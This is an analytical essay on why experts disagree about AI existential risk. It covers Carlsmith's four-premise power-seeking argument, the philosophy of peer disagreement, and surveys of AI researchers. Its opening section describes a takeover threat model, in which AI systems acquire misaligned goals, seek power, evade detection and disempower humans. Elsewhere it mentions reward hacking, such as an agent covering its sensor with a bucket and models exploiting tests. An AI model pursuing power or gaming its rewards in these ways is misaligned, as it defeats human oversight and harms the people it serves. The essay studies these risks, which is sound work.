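# Experts who reject the arguments for AI existential risk: how much doubt their rejection warrants and what explains it

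## The risk arguments and what it means for an expert to reject them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover. Researchers have debated this risk for decades, and leading AI experts disagree about its size. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, think that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

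The gap remains large even when the extremes are left out. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, had 22 people debate AI existential risk for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median forecast at the end was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other, a factor of about 170. The organisers had picked the participants because they disagreed, so the result shows how far apart the two camps were but not how many experts belong to each.

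This puts an outsider in an awkward position. If an argument for the risk convinces her, she knows that it has failed to convince people with far more knowledge than she has. If it leaves her cold, she knows that it has persuaded others who are just as well qualified. She can try to work out what the experts' disagreement is worth as evidence, but first she needs to know what the sceptics among them are rejecting. ("Sceptic" here means an expert who gives the risk arguments little or no credence, and "concerned expert" means one who thinks they establish a substantial risk. Neither word implies that its bearer is right.)

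### The main argument

Several lines of reasoning lead to the same conclusion. The one that critics most often discuss received a careful statement from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He used six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and set 2070 as the deadline. They compress into four:

1. People will build very capable, goal-directed AI systems. Carlsmith has in mind systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a realistic grasp of what power would let them do. Such systems would be useful, which gives people a reason to build them.
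2. The goals of these systems may differ from ours. Developers reward what they can measure, and the measure can come apart from what they want. In one experiment an agent earned its reward by keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.
3. Such systems could gain decisive power. Behind this premise stands instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources, because those means help with almost any goal.
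4. Society may not correct this in time. Carlsmith expects people to notice and fix early misbehaviour in weak systems, and he thinks that this may well be enough. His doubt is that noticing a problem is different from solving it, that more capable systems will be better at avoiding detection, and that some developers will press on regardless.

The last step, which Carlsmith lists as a separate premise, is that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. Other authors divide the argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) condenses it into misalignment, power-seeking, disempowerment and catastrophe, with no separate step for society's response.

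Carlsmith assigned each premise a credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability. Multiplied together, these gave about 5% in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall figure to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative. People who multiply probabilities through a long argument may judge the later premises without imagining that the earlier ones are true. They also tend to avoid giving any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the product.

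### Five positions that people call rejection

An expert may think the argument invalid, meaning that the conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) makes this kind of objection to one step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument also requires the stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

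Whether this objection challenges the argument's validity depends on the version of the argument. Nick Bostrom's 2012 version argues from the usefulness of power to the conclusion that an AI would pursue it, so the objection is that the conclusion doesn't follow. Carlsmith's version lists power-seeking as a premise, so the objection there is that a premise is false or unsupported.

The second position is to deny a premise, and it covers very different opinions. Thorstad mentions critics who doubt that anyone can build sufficiently powerful systems by 2070, and others who question whether the worst kind of disempowerment would happen. He also mentions that one could deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, perhaps because wiser successors would replace us. A philosopher who took that last view could think human extinction quite likely and still appear in a list of people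 who reject the argument.

A false premise also defeats only the arguments that depend on it. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, includes several that do not require AI systems to have bad goals. One is that AI speeds up the development of other dangerous technologies and makes them available to more people. An expert who is sure that AI will remain a tool has an answer to Carlsmith but still needs one to this argument.

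The third position is that the risk is real but small, often under 1%. A hypothetical expert, Maria Lund, who builds language models, might give the first premise 80%, the second 50% if the first holds, the third 25% if the first two hold, and the fourth 10% if the other three hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1%. She accepts that the result would be a catastrophe. She finds none of the premises absurd, and she reached her estimate by following the argument step by step.

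Suppose Lund puts the chance that AI will end humanity at 1%. In a public debate on whether that outcome is likely, she speaks for the sceptics against an opponent at 25%, and the audience hears her reject the argument. A week later, with the same estimate, she sits on a panel that advises a government on disasters. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so she may well be the most alarmed person in the room. Some real sceptics also regard a 1% risk as serious. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited their sceptics from people who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. One of these sceptics remarked that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

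Low forecasts also depend on how a survey defines catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that held the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A world in which AI systems rule over billions of living humans would not qualify, though it would under Carlsmith's definition if it drastically reduced the value of the futures open to humanity. One concerned participant lowered a forecast partly by moving probability from catastrophe to AI takeover. The sceptics, whose median for existential catastrophe was 0.12%, gave 1% to the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets a lower threshold for catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. Two experts with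 the same expectations about the future can therefore report very different percentages in different surveys.

The fourth ground for rejecting the arguments is that the technology is still distant. Field asked 111 AI experts whether artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and separately whether people overstate the catastrophic risks. Between 42% and 43% agreed with each statement. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so unless many people skipped questions, close to a fifth of the sample must have agreed both that the technology is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned. They may have taken the first view to be about their own work and the second to be about the profession. Whatever the explanation, agreement with "too far away" is poor evidence that someone thinks the argument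 is wrong.

Fifth, an expert may hold that the risk should not be a priority. This judgement depends on what else the risk is ranked against. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% of them chose the most common pick, weapons and cyberattacks. An expert could leave a risk off such a list and still think it serious, especially if they expect it after 2030.

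The best-known public statement on the subject is also about priority. The Center for AI Safety published it in May 2023, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contains no probability, so Lund could sign it while putting the risk at 1%, and a colleague who puts it at 10% could refuse because she thinks pandemics should come first.

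### Who counts as an expert

The four premises belong to different disciplines. People who build AI systems know what current methods can do and are best placed to judge the first premise, but they learn little from their work about how governments respond to a slow emergency. AI safety researchers study how systems acquire unwanted goals and whether anyone could detect them, which bears on the second and third premises. Philosophers can test whether the steps follow and whether the outcome would be bad. Social scientists have the relevant training for the fourth premise, which concerns institutions, competition and regulation. Forecasters are skilled at turning mixed evidence into accurate probabilities. Their track record comes mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has yet been able to check their forecasts about 2100. In one large competition that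 Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

These groups are often unfamiliar with each other's concepts. Of Field's respondents, most of whom were machine learning academics, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. The safety researchers knew less about some standard machine learning concepts, but the sample included only about ten of them.

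A single paper can cross the boundary too. To support his case, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which he takes as a sign that capable systems will not follow badly specified goals to absurd lengths. Carlsmith had argued that a system may clearly know how we want it to behave and still reveal little about its objectives. Closer analysis of the argument cannot settle this, because it is an empirical question about what training produces, and a chatbot's answer to one hypothetical question is weak evidence on it.

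Someone can support the claim that "experts" take existential risk from AI seriously, or the claim that they do not, by choosing which group to cite. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists were more pessimistic than "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accuracy in short-range tournaments. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

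### Credence and the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence, such as an expert's opinion, should change a reader's credence. Suppose a commuter's bus fails to run on one morning in ten. Before she leaves home, her credence that it is missing today is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. At the stop she finds a crowd. She knows from experience that a crowd gathers on 80% of the mornings when the bus does not come and on 20% of the others. A crowd is therefore four times as likely if the bus is missing as if it is running, so the likelihood ratio is four. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 9, or a credence of about 31%. If crowds were equally common on both kinds of morning, the ratio would be one, and she would learn nothing about the bus from a crowd of any size.

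An expert's rejection of the risk arguments can be evidence that they fail. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more probable the rejection is if the arguments fail than if they are sound. If an expert would have rejected them in either case, the likelihood ratio is one and her rejection is no evidence against them, even if she is brilliant.

The probability someone ends up with depends as much on where they started as on the likelihood ratio. As an example of a fairly informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic at 1% who would move to 3.37% if a certain warning sign appeared by 2030 and to 0.41% if it did not. The rise to 3.37% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in favour of catastrophe. A sceptic who made that move would have responded to the evidence almost as strongly as the commuter did, but would still look like a sceptic to anyone at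 20%.

### The argument from expert opinion

Expert opinion is itself an argument for the risk, the last of the ten on AI Impacts' list. Its first premise is that the people best placed to judge the risk are AI researchers, forecasting experts, specialists in AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others. The second is that the median members of these groups frequently put substantial credence, for example between 0.4% and 5%, on human extinction or a similar disempowerment from AI. (The wiki version, *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, gives only the 5%.) In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, according to the group's *FAQ* on its methods.

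AI Impacts itself makes the main counterargument, that most of these groups have shown no skill at forecasting. It knows of none that has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. The experts also presumably formed their views by weighing the other nine arguments, so a reader who has already weighed those should be wary of counting the experts' conclusion as a tenth, independent reason. Selection is another problem, at least for the specialists in AI risk. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about these issues are "heavily" selected for being concerned about them, and he expects this to influence his judgement in ways he cannot fully correct.

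Concerned experts can point out that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance of disaster, and sceptics can reply that a researcher at 5% thinks it nineteen times more likely that no disaster will happen. The labels also depend on the setting. AI Impacts counts 0.4%, the low end of its range, as "substantial credence", but the same estimate would have qualified someone for the sceptics' group in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues. If nobody has shown that they can predict such events, that is a reason to doubt both Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero estimate.

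## Deciding whether disagreement is evidence at all

Peter Hale, a hypothetical journalist, has read Carlsmith's argument closely, finds it strong and puts the risk at 20%. He interviews Maria Lund, who builds language models and puts it at 1%. Lund is an engaged expert, meaning she has relevant expertise and can state the risk arguments in a form their defenders accept. They spend an afternoon discussing the argument's premises, and neither persuades the other. Hale has learned that a capable person considered the same arguments and reached a much lower estimate, but he has learned no new facts about AI. He has to decide whether her disagreement should lower his 20%.

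Philosophers study a simpler version of Hale's problem. They imagine two epistemic peers, people who are about equally well informed and equally able to judge a question, and ask whether either should move towards the other's view when they find that they disagree. They call such a move conciliation.

### The equal weight view

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses a story about a restaurant bill to argue for conciliation. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One of them works out in his head that each share is $43, and another, just as confident, gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

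Christensen's rule is that the diner must explain the disagreement without relying on his own sum. He can't argue that the share is $43, so his friend must have slipped, because she could say the same about $45. But if she says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, he has an independent reason to keep his answer. Checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and he has no reason to think that she made the check.

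*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) supports the same conclusion with a reductio. Two friends judge a long series of horse races without learning who won. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident that she is right each time they disagree. By the end of the series she could be extremely confident that she is the better judge, with no evidence except that they had disagreed a lot. Elga finds this absurd. On his equal weight view, her confidence that she is right should match how likely she thought it was, before thinking the question through, that she would be right if they disagreed.

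The rule also covers people who are not peers. If Hale would have said beforehand that Lund is the better judge of what training methods produce, he should move more than halfway towards her view on that premise. He may have reason to move less on how governments respond to a slow emergency. If they were peers on the whole question, splitting the difference between 20% and 1% would take him to about 10%, although other ways of averaging give lower figures.

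Hale might feel that 1% is more like the $450 answer than the $45 one. Elga accepts that finding a friend's answer insane can be a reason to trust your own, but that reason may disappear if she finds yours equally insane. When two people have often been incredulous at each other's answers, and each has had to concede about half the time, incredulity favours neither of them. Hale and Lund have no such history, but sceptics and concerned experts are incredulous at each other, so incredulity gives neither camp an obvious advantage.

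Elga denies that everyone must therefore suspend judgement on every controversial question. He imagines Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They also disagree about whether human beings have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion. Likewise, in the AI dispute, a concerned expert who thinks Lund is wrong about how goals form in training and how hard competition pushes companies will not expect her to be right about the risk.

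Lund can use the same escape against the concerned expert, which gives each camp a standing excuse to ignore the other. Christensen, who is stricter than Elga, discusses the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who kept his political and philosophical opinions by supposing that he had some insight his equally able opponents lacked. Christensen replies that the disagreement itself cannot show who has the insight. Hale has no long record of firm opinions about machine learning against which to judge Lund, so Elga's escape is less use to him than to a veteran of the debate. On either philosopher's account, he should move meaningfully toward her view.

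### The total evidence view

The main objection to the equal weight view is that it makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people study the same material, and one ends up 80% confident of a hypothesis and the other 20%, where 20% is the correct response. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the material supports. Kelly points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that they still have the material, along with two new pieces of evidence, their own reactions, which are about equally strong and point in opposite directions. Their total evidence therefore still favors the same side as the material, though less strongly than the material alone. The person who read the material correctly should move, but not as far as the person who misread it. Kelly calls this the total evidence view.

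He adds a case in which two peers err in the same direction. The evidence supports 30% confidence in a hypothesis, but one of them is 70% confident and the other 90%. They meet and split the difference at 80%. On the equal weight view their confidence is now reasonable, although neither had good grounds for it before they met. On that view, two sceptics who had each carelessly dismissed the risk arguments could make their dismissal reasonable by meeting and averaging their views, and two people who had each been frightened into accepting the arguments could do the same for their acceptance.

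Kelly thinks that even people who are right should give weight to their critics' disagreement. He describes a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a famous conjecture. A colleague studies it carefully and declares it unsound. A second and a third, whom she keeps from influencing one another, also reject it, and eventually the whole profession does. Although her proof is sound, she should become less certain of it, starting with the first colleague's rejection. She has no "God's eye" view of who has judged the proof correctly, so each rejection is evidence, though misleading, that she made a mistake.

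So if the risk arguments are as strong as Hale thinks, he can stay nearer to 20% than to 1%, and if he has overrated them, he should move below the midpoint. But he doesn't know whether he has overrated them. Kelly answers that someone who recognises what the evidence supports is better justified in thinking so than someone who merely seems to recognise it. Kelly also admits that good and bad reasoning can feel the same from the inside. The total evidence view may well be correct about what Hale ought to believe, but it gives him no way to find out except to go back over the premises.

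Kelly holds that a real proof is strong enough evidence to survive a good deal of disagreement. Each of Carlsmith's premises, however, calls for a judgement about an unfamiliar future, so disagreement should reduce confidence in Hale's reading of them much more than in the mathematician's proof.

The two views also converge as the number of peers grows. Kelly accepts that if enough people judge the evidence independently, their opinions will outweigh any one person's reading of it. The practical difference is therefore largest in a case like Hale's, where one careful reader disagrees with one careful critic.

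### Whether an expert's reasons make her opinion redundant

Hale could object that he has already heard Lund's reasons. If her 1% rests on reasons he has examined and found weak, lowering his estimate because of her opinion would count those reasons twice. Kelly made a similar objection in an earlier paper. For the same reason, AI Impacts warns against counting expert opinion as a tenth argument for the risk.

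The objection is right that Lund's opinion is worth less to Hale once he knows what it is based on. It doesn't follow that her opinion is worth nothing, because it also bears on whether Hale weighed the considerations properly. Kelly himself later gave up his scepticism on this point. Christensen gives the example of a doctor who has just worked out a patient's dosage and then learns that he has taken a drug that makes 99% of people bungle such calculations. He must ask someone to check the dosage, even if he is in the 1% the drug doesn't affect. He has learned nothing new about the patient, but he now has reason to distrust his own calculation.

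Christensen argues that a real critic makes it more probable that we are wrong, whereas an imaginary one only reminds us that we could be, which we already knew. Meeting Lund therefore gives Hale something he could not get by imagining an intelligent critic who rejects the arguments. And if Hale has misjudged a premise, he will probably make the same mistake again when he imagines how an intelligent person would judge it.

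Lund's stated reasons may also be only part of the basis for her view. She may have watched hundreds of training runs go wrong in dull and harmless ways, and all of them may have influenced her 50% for the second premise, though she could describe only a few in an interview. The same is true of a safety researcher on the other side who has spent years watching models exploit badly designed tests. Listening to their arguments for an afternoon does not give Hale everything their opinions are based on.

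How much evidence Lund's disagreement still provides depends on how easily he can check her reasons. If he finds that she multiplied her four probabilities wrongly, he can replace her total with the correct product, because he has found an error that she would acknowledge. If he merely thinks that her 10% for the fourth premise is too low, he knows that they disagree but has not yet found a mistake.

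### Choosing between experts from the outside

Most people will never examine the premises in any detail. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) identifies five sources of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between specialists who contradict each other: the arguments the specialists offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the specialists' competence (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

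A layperson often can't tell whether an argument is sound. Goldman thinks she may still be able to tell how it fares in debate, for example whether one expert answers objections that the other leaves unanswered. This helps somewhat in the AI dispute, because someone with no technical training can see that Carlsmith had already replied to Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's refusal, and can look for a rejoinder. But she can't tell who is right about what training produces, and she may mistake fluency for a better case.

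Credentials settle very little, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, and the first two are alarmed about AI while LeCun is not. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post, discusses how much their standing should count on this question. All three stayed with neural networks through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, and the field later proved them right. But they were drawn to neural networks largely because brains have them, which the post describes as the wrong reason, and like nearly everyone they failed to foresee the speed of recent progress. The post concludes that the three deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any single expert deserves less weight on AI risk than on most other problems. It mentions a friend who accepted the risk arguments because Hinton did, and argues that he changed his mind too much. That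 seems right, since LeCun has similar standing and disagrees with Hinton.

Track records would be the best evidence if the experts had relevant ones. In Goldman's example, a layperson cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse but can check whether it happens on the predicted day. A forecast of human extinction cannot usefully be checked this way, because nobody would be left to use the result if it came true. Experts do make predictions about what AI systems will be able to do within a year or two, and laypeople can check those. Successful predictions are mainly evidence of good judgement on the first premise, that people will build very capable systems. They are much weaker evidence of good judgement about whether society would correct a problem in time.

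It is hard to discount experts for their interests and biases when both sides have them. The philosopher Guerrero suspects that laypeople usually face experts who may all have biases or interests of their own, and he asks whether this makes the layperson's position hopeless.

Goldman argues that the number of experts on each side adds no evidence when the experts merely repeat one another. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Once we know his opinion, the likelihood ratio for each follower's agreement is therefore one, and the followers add no evidence, however many there are. A follower who might have noticed the guru's mistakes and objected does add some. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted the distinction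 between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. A student who believes what her teacher believes may be perfectly reliable, but her opinion adds no evidence to the teacher's.

On both sides of the AI dispute, experts' views can depend on where they trained or work. In a machine learning department where students learn early on that talk of extinction is science fiction, fifty sceptics may represent only a handful of separate judgements. The same goes for fifty worried researchers at a safety institute that recruits people because they are already worried.

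*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is pessimistic about both ways a layperson can approach a dispute between experts, judging the issue and judging the experts. The experts' training gives them a large advantage over her on the issue, and according to the article, judging the experts probably won't reliably leave her with a better justified opinion. That doubt is fair in the AI dispute if she wants to pick a winner, but she doesn't have to pick one. If Goldman's sources fail to separate the two sides, she has a reason not to adopt either side's confidence.

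### Modesty and its critics

Two works from 2017 disagree about how far people should apply this in practice. Gregory Lewis, in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, argues that in most cases we should pay almost no attention to which view we find most persuasive, and should follow an idealised consensus of experts instead. He distinguishes the view a person reaches by their own reasoning from what they believe all things considered. Hale could still say that the arguments suggest a 20% risk to him, but use a lower number when making decisions.

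Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest advocates of the risk arguments, attacks this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Before deferring to experts, he wants to know whether their institutions reward anyone for being right. One of his examples is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he believed was far too tight. Its leaders had little to gain personally from a better policy, so he thought an outsider who had followed certain economists' arguments could reasonably conclude that the bank was making an expensive mistake.

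By that test, AI researchers deserve little deference on existential risk, since hardly anyone's career depends on correctly estimating the chance of extinction by 2100. But the same is true of the experts who are worried about it. Experts with poor incentives may also be unreliable without Hale being any better. He needs some reason to think his own judgement more reliable than theirs before he prefers it, and nobody is rewarding him for accuracy. Yudkowsky also had economists to side with, so he was choosing between experts, and Goldman's question of how to choose well applied to him too.

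Modesty is hard to apply here because there is no consensus to follow. In the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, the AI specialists' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. A modest reader's estimate would be well above LeCun's and very far below Yampolskiy's, but the exact figure would depend on whom she counted as an expert, which modesty doesn't determine.

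Being confident about modesty is also somewhat awkward. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen said that he is significantly less confident in conciliation than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but that he suspects he is still "a bit more confident" in it than the theory permits.

### How deference can mislead a group, and how its reverse can mislead anyone

Adjusting to other people's opinions can make each person more accurate and still make the group less accurate. If everyone who works on AI risk adjusts to everyone else, fewer people will work through the arguments for themselves, and a mistake by one respected researcher can spread through the field. Anyone who later surveys the field will count the same mistake many times. Christensen concedes it is quite plausible that knowledge advances best when people defend a variety of answers, and that human psychology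 may make this easier for researchers who are overconfident in their own hypotheses. But he maintains that their overconfidence is irrational even if it is useful.

Lewis's distinction could help limit the damage. Researchers can argue from their own reading of the evidence, and say so, but use the adjusted figure when they advise a government. We would learn more from a survey that asked for both numbers than from one that left respondents to guess which to give.

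Some people become more worried about AI risk when a sceptic they distrust dismisses it. Elga's theory allows for this in principle, because if someone has been wrong consistently enough about related questions, their disagreement can give you a reason to be more confident. But the condition is demanding, since the sceptic must reject sound arguments more often than unsound ones. A critic of deep learning might reject nine out of ten sound arguments for AI risk and also nine out of ten unsound ones. He would get nearly all the sound ones wrong, yet his rejection of the next argument would be no evidence about whether it is sound, because he was equally likely to reject it either way. Rudeness or a string of failed predictions about chatbots would not show that he rejects sound arguments more often than unsound ones. At worst, they are grounds for ignoring him, which would leave our credence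 where it was.

### When a rejection carries no evidence

Kelly compares other people's beliefs to litmus paper. Paper that turns red is evidence of an acid because it probably would not have turned red in anything else. If it turned red in every liquid, it would be useless. Likewise, Lund's rejection of the arguments is useless to Hale only if its likelihood ratio is exactly one, given everything else he knows. This could happen if she had settled on her answer before reading the arguments and nothing in them could have moved her, or if she were only repeating a colleague whose opinion Hale had already taken into account.

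Showing that Lund is partly biased is not enough to dismiss her rejection of the arguments. Suppose that pride in her work gives her a 60% chance of rejecting them even if they are sound, and that the chance would be 90% if they were unsound. Her rejection is then one and a half times as likely if the arguments are unsound, so it is still weak evidence against them. To dismiss it completely, Hale would have to show that the quality of the arguments made no difference to her verdict, and to dismiss the sceptics as a group he would have to show the same of all of them.

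He would also have to show it without assuming that the arguments are sound. If he reasons that the case for the risk is strong, so anyone who rejects it must be biased or obtuse, he is doing what the diner did when he took his own answer of $43 as proof that his friend had made a mistake. He needs an independent fact about how the sceptics reached their opinion. The easiest one to look for is whether they have studied the arguments.

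## Counting the experts who reject the arguments and have studied them

Peter Hale needs a rough idea of how many sceptics there are before he can ask whether they have studied the risk arguments. Several organisations have surveyed AI researchers about catastrophic risk, with broadly similar results. There is far less evidence on what the researchers had read before they answered.

### How much risk AI researchers see

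The longest series of surveys covers people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 in the title took part in the fourth survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses (10%), and then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

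Each respondent gets one of three questions at random. The main one is how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant covers only cases where this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI, and the other covers only the next 100 years. Every respondent also gets a separate question about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes", with human extinction as the example.

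From 2016 to 2023 the median answer was 5% every time, except on the variant about loss of control, where it was 10%. This is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two variants, so nobody contradicted themselves. Still, the result suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind and that a small change in wording can double the median.

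Portfolio reports that the median on the main question rose to 10% in the latest survey. The mean rose much less, from the 16.2% that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives for 2023 to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of the answers change. With the three variants of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 the share giving at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

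That leaves 49% of the latest respondents below 10%. This group includes everyone who answered 5%, so 49% is the most that could be sceptics. The experts near zero are harder to count, because people are bad at writing down very small probabilities. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says it wouldn't surprise her if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual way.

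AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number will write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good defence of the median, but it does not help with counting sceptics, because someone who answers 1% might think the risk is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

Researchers' general attitude to AI is also a poor guide to whether they reject the arguments. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

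### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to the fourth survey did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. A reader made this criticism of the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate, in the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had.

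Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. If many sceptics did the same, the survey undercounts the people Hale is looking for.

AI Impacts took several precautions. It wrote to each author individually, paid people to take part, and in 2023 described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. A very small informal poll suggested that people like Dietterich might make up roughly a tenth of those who don't respond. If that is right, all of them put the risk below 10%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, then the share of researchers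 who put the risk at 10% or more in the latest survey would fall from 51% to about 46%.

The other non-respondents may differ from the people who answered, though. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, which would be a serious bias, their true share of the field would still be about 34%.

An audience that did select itself gave very different answers. People at the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. Changes to the wording and the two years between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but most of the AI Impacts respondents evidently did not come from a similar group.

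The best defence of the surveys uses a question about how much thought people had given to "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate in 2023 was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have filled in a questionnaire because they were alarmed about it, so committed worriers did not produce the 5%. This defence has a drawback for Hale, because the answers of people who had hardly thought about the question are very weak evidence about whether the arguments are sound.

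Some of the bias may also run the other way. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from such companies and from universities, and found the academics more sceptical that AI would improve itself explosively. A survey that draws on published papers may therefore overrepresent sceptics of that idea. The company researchers may know more or may merely share their employers' expectations.

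### Forecasting panels and smaller polls

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within a five-year period. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article, the median expert forecast was 0.3% by 2030 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 2.4% by 2100. These figures leave out any loss of control in which most people survive, so they aren't directly comparable with the 10% from AI Impacts.

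The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the panel also forecast the risk by 2100 under two scenarios for 2030. The median expert put the risk at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by then, and at 10% if it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. Some of what looks like doubt about the risk arguments must therefore be doubt about how quickly AI will improve. An expert who gives 2% because she expects slow progress might give 10% if she came to expect rapid progress, even if her other views stayed the same.

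Smaller polls find a similar spread of opinion. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a poll of 50 researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. In that poll, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at between 60% and 80%, while other respondents called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said that nobody knows enough to give an estimate. They are missing from any list of percentages, and they have neither accepted the arguments nor said that the arguments fail.

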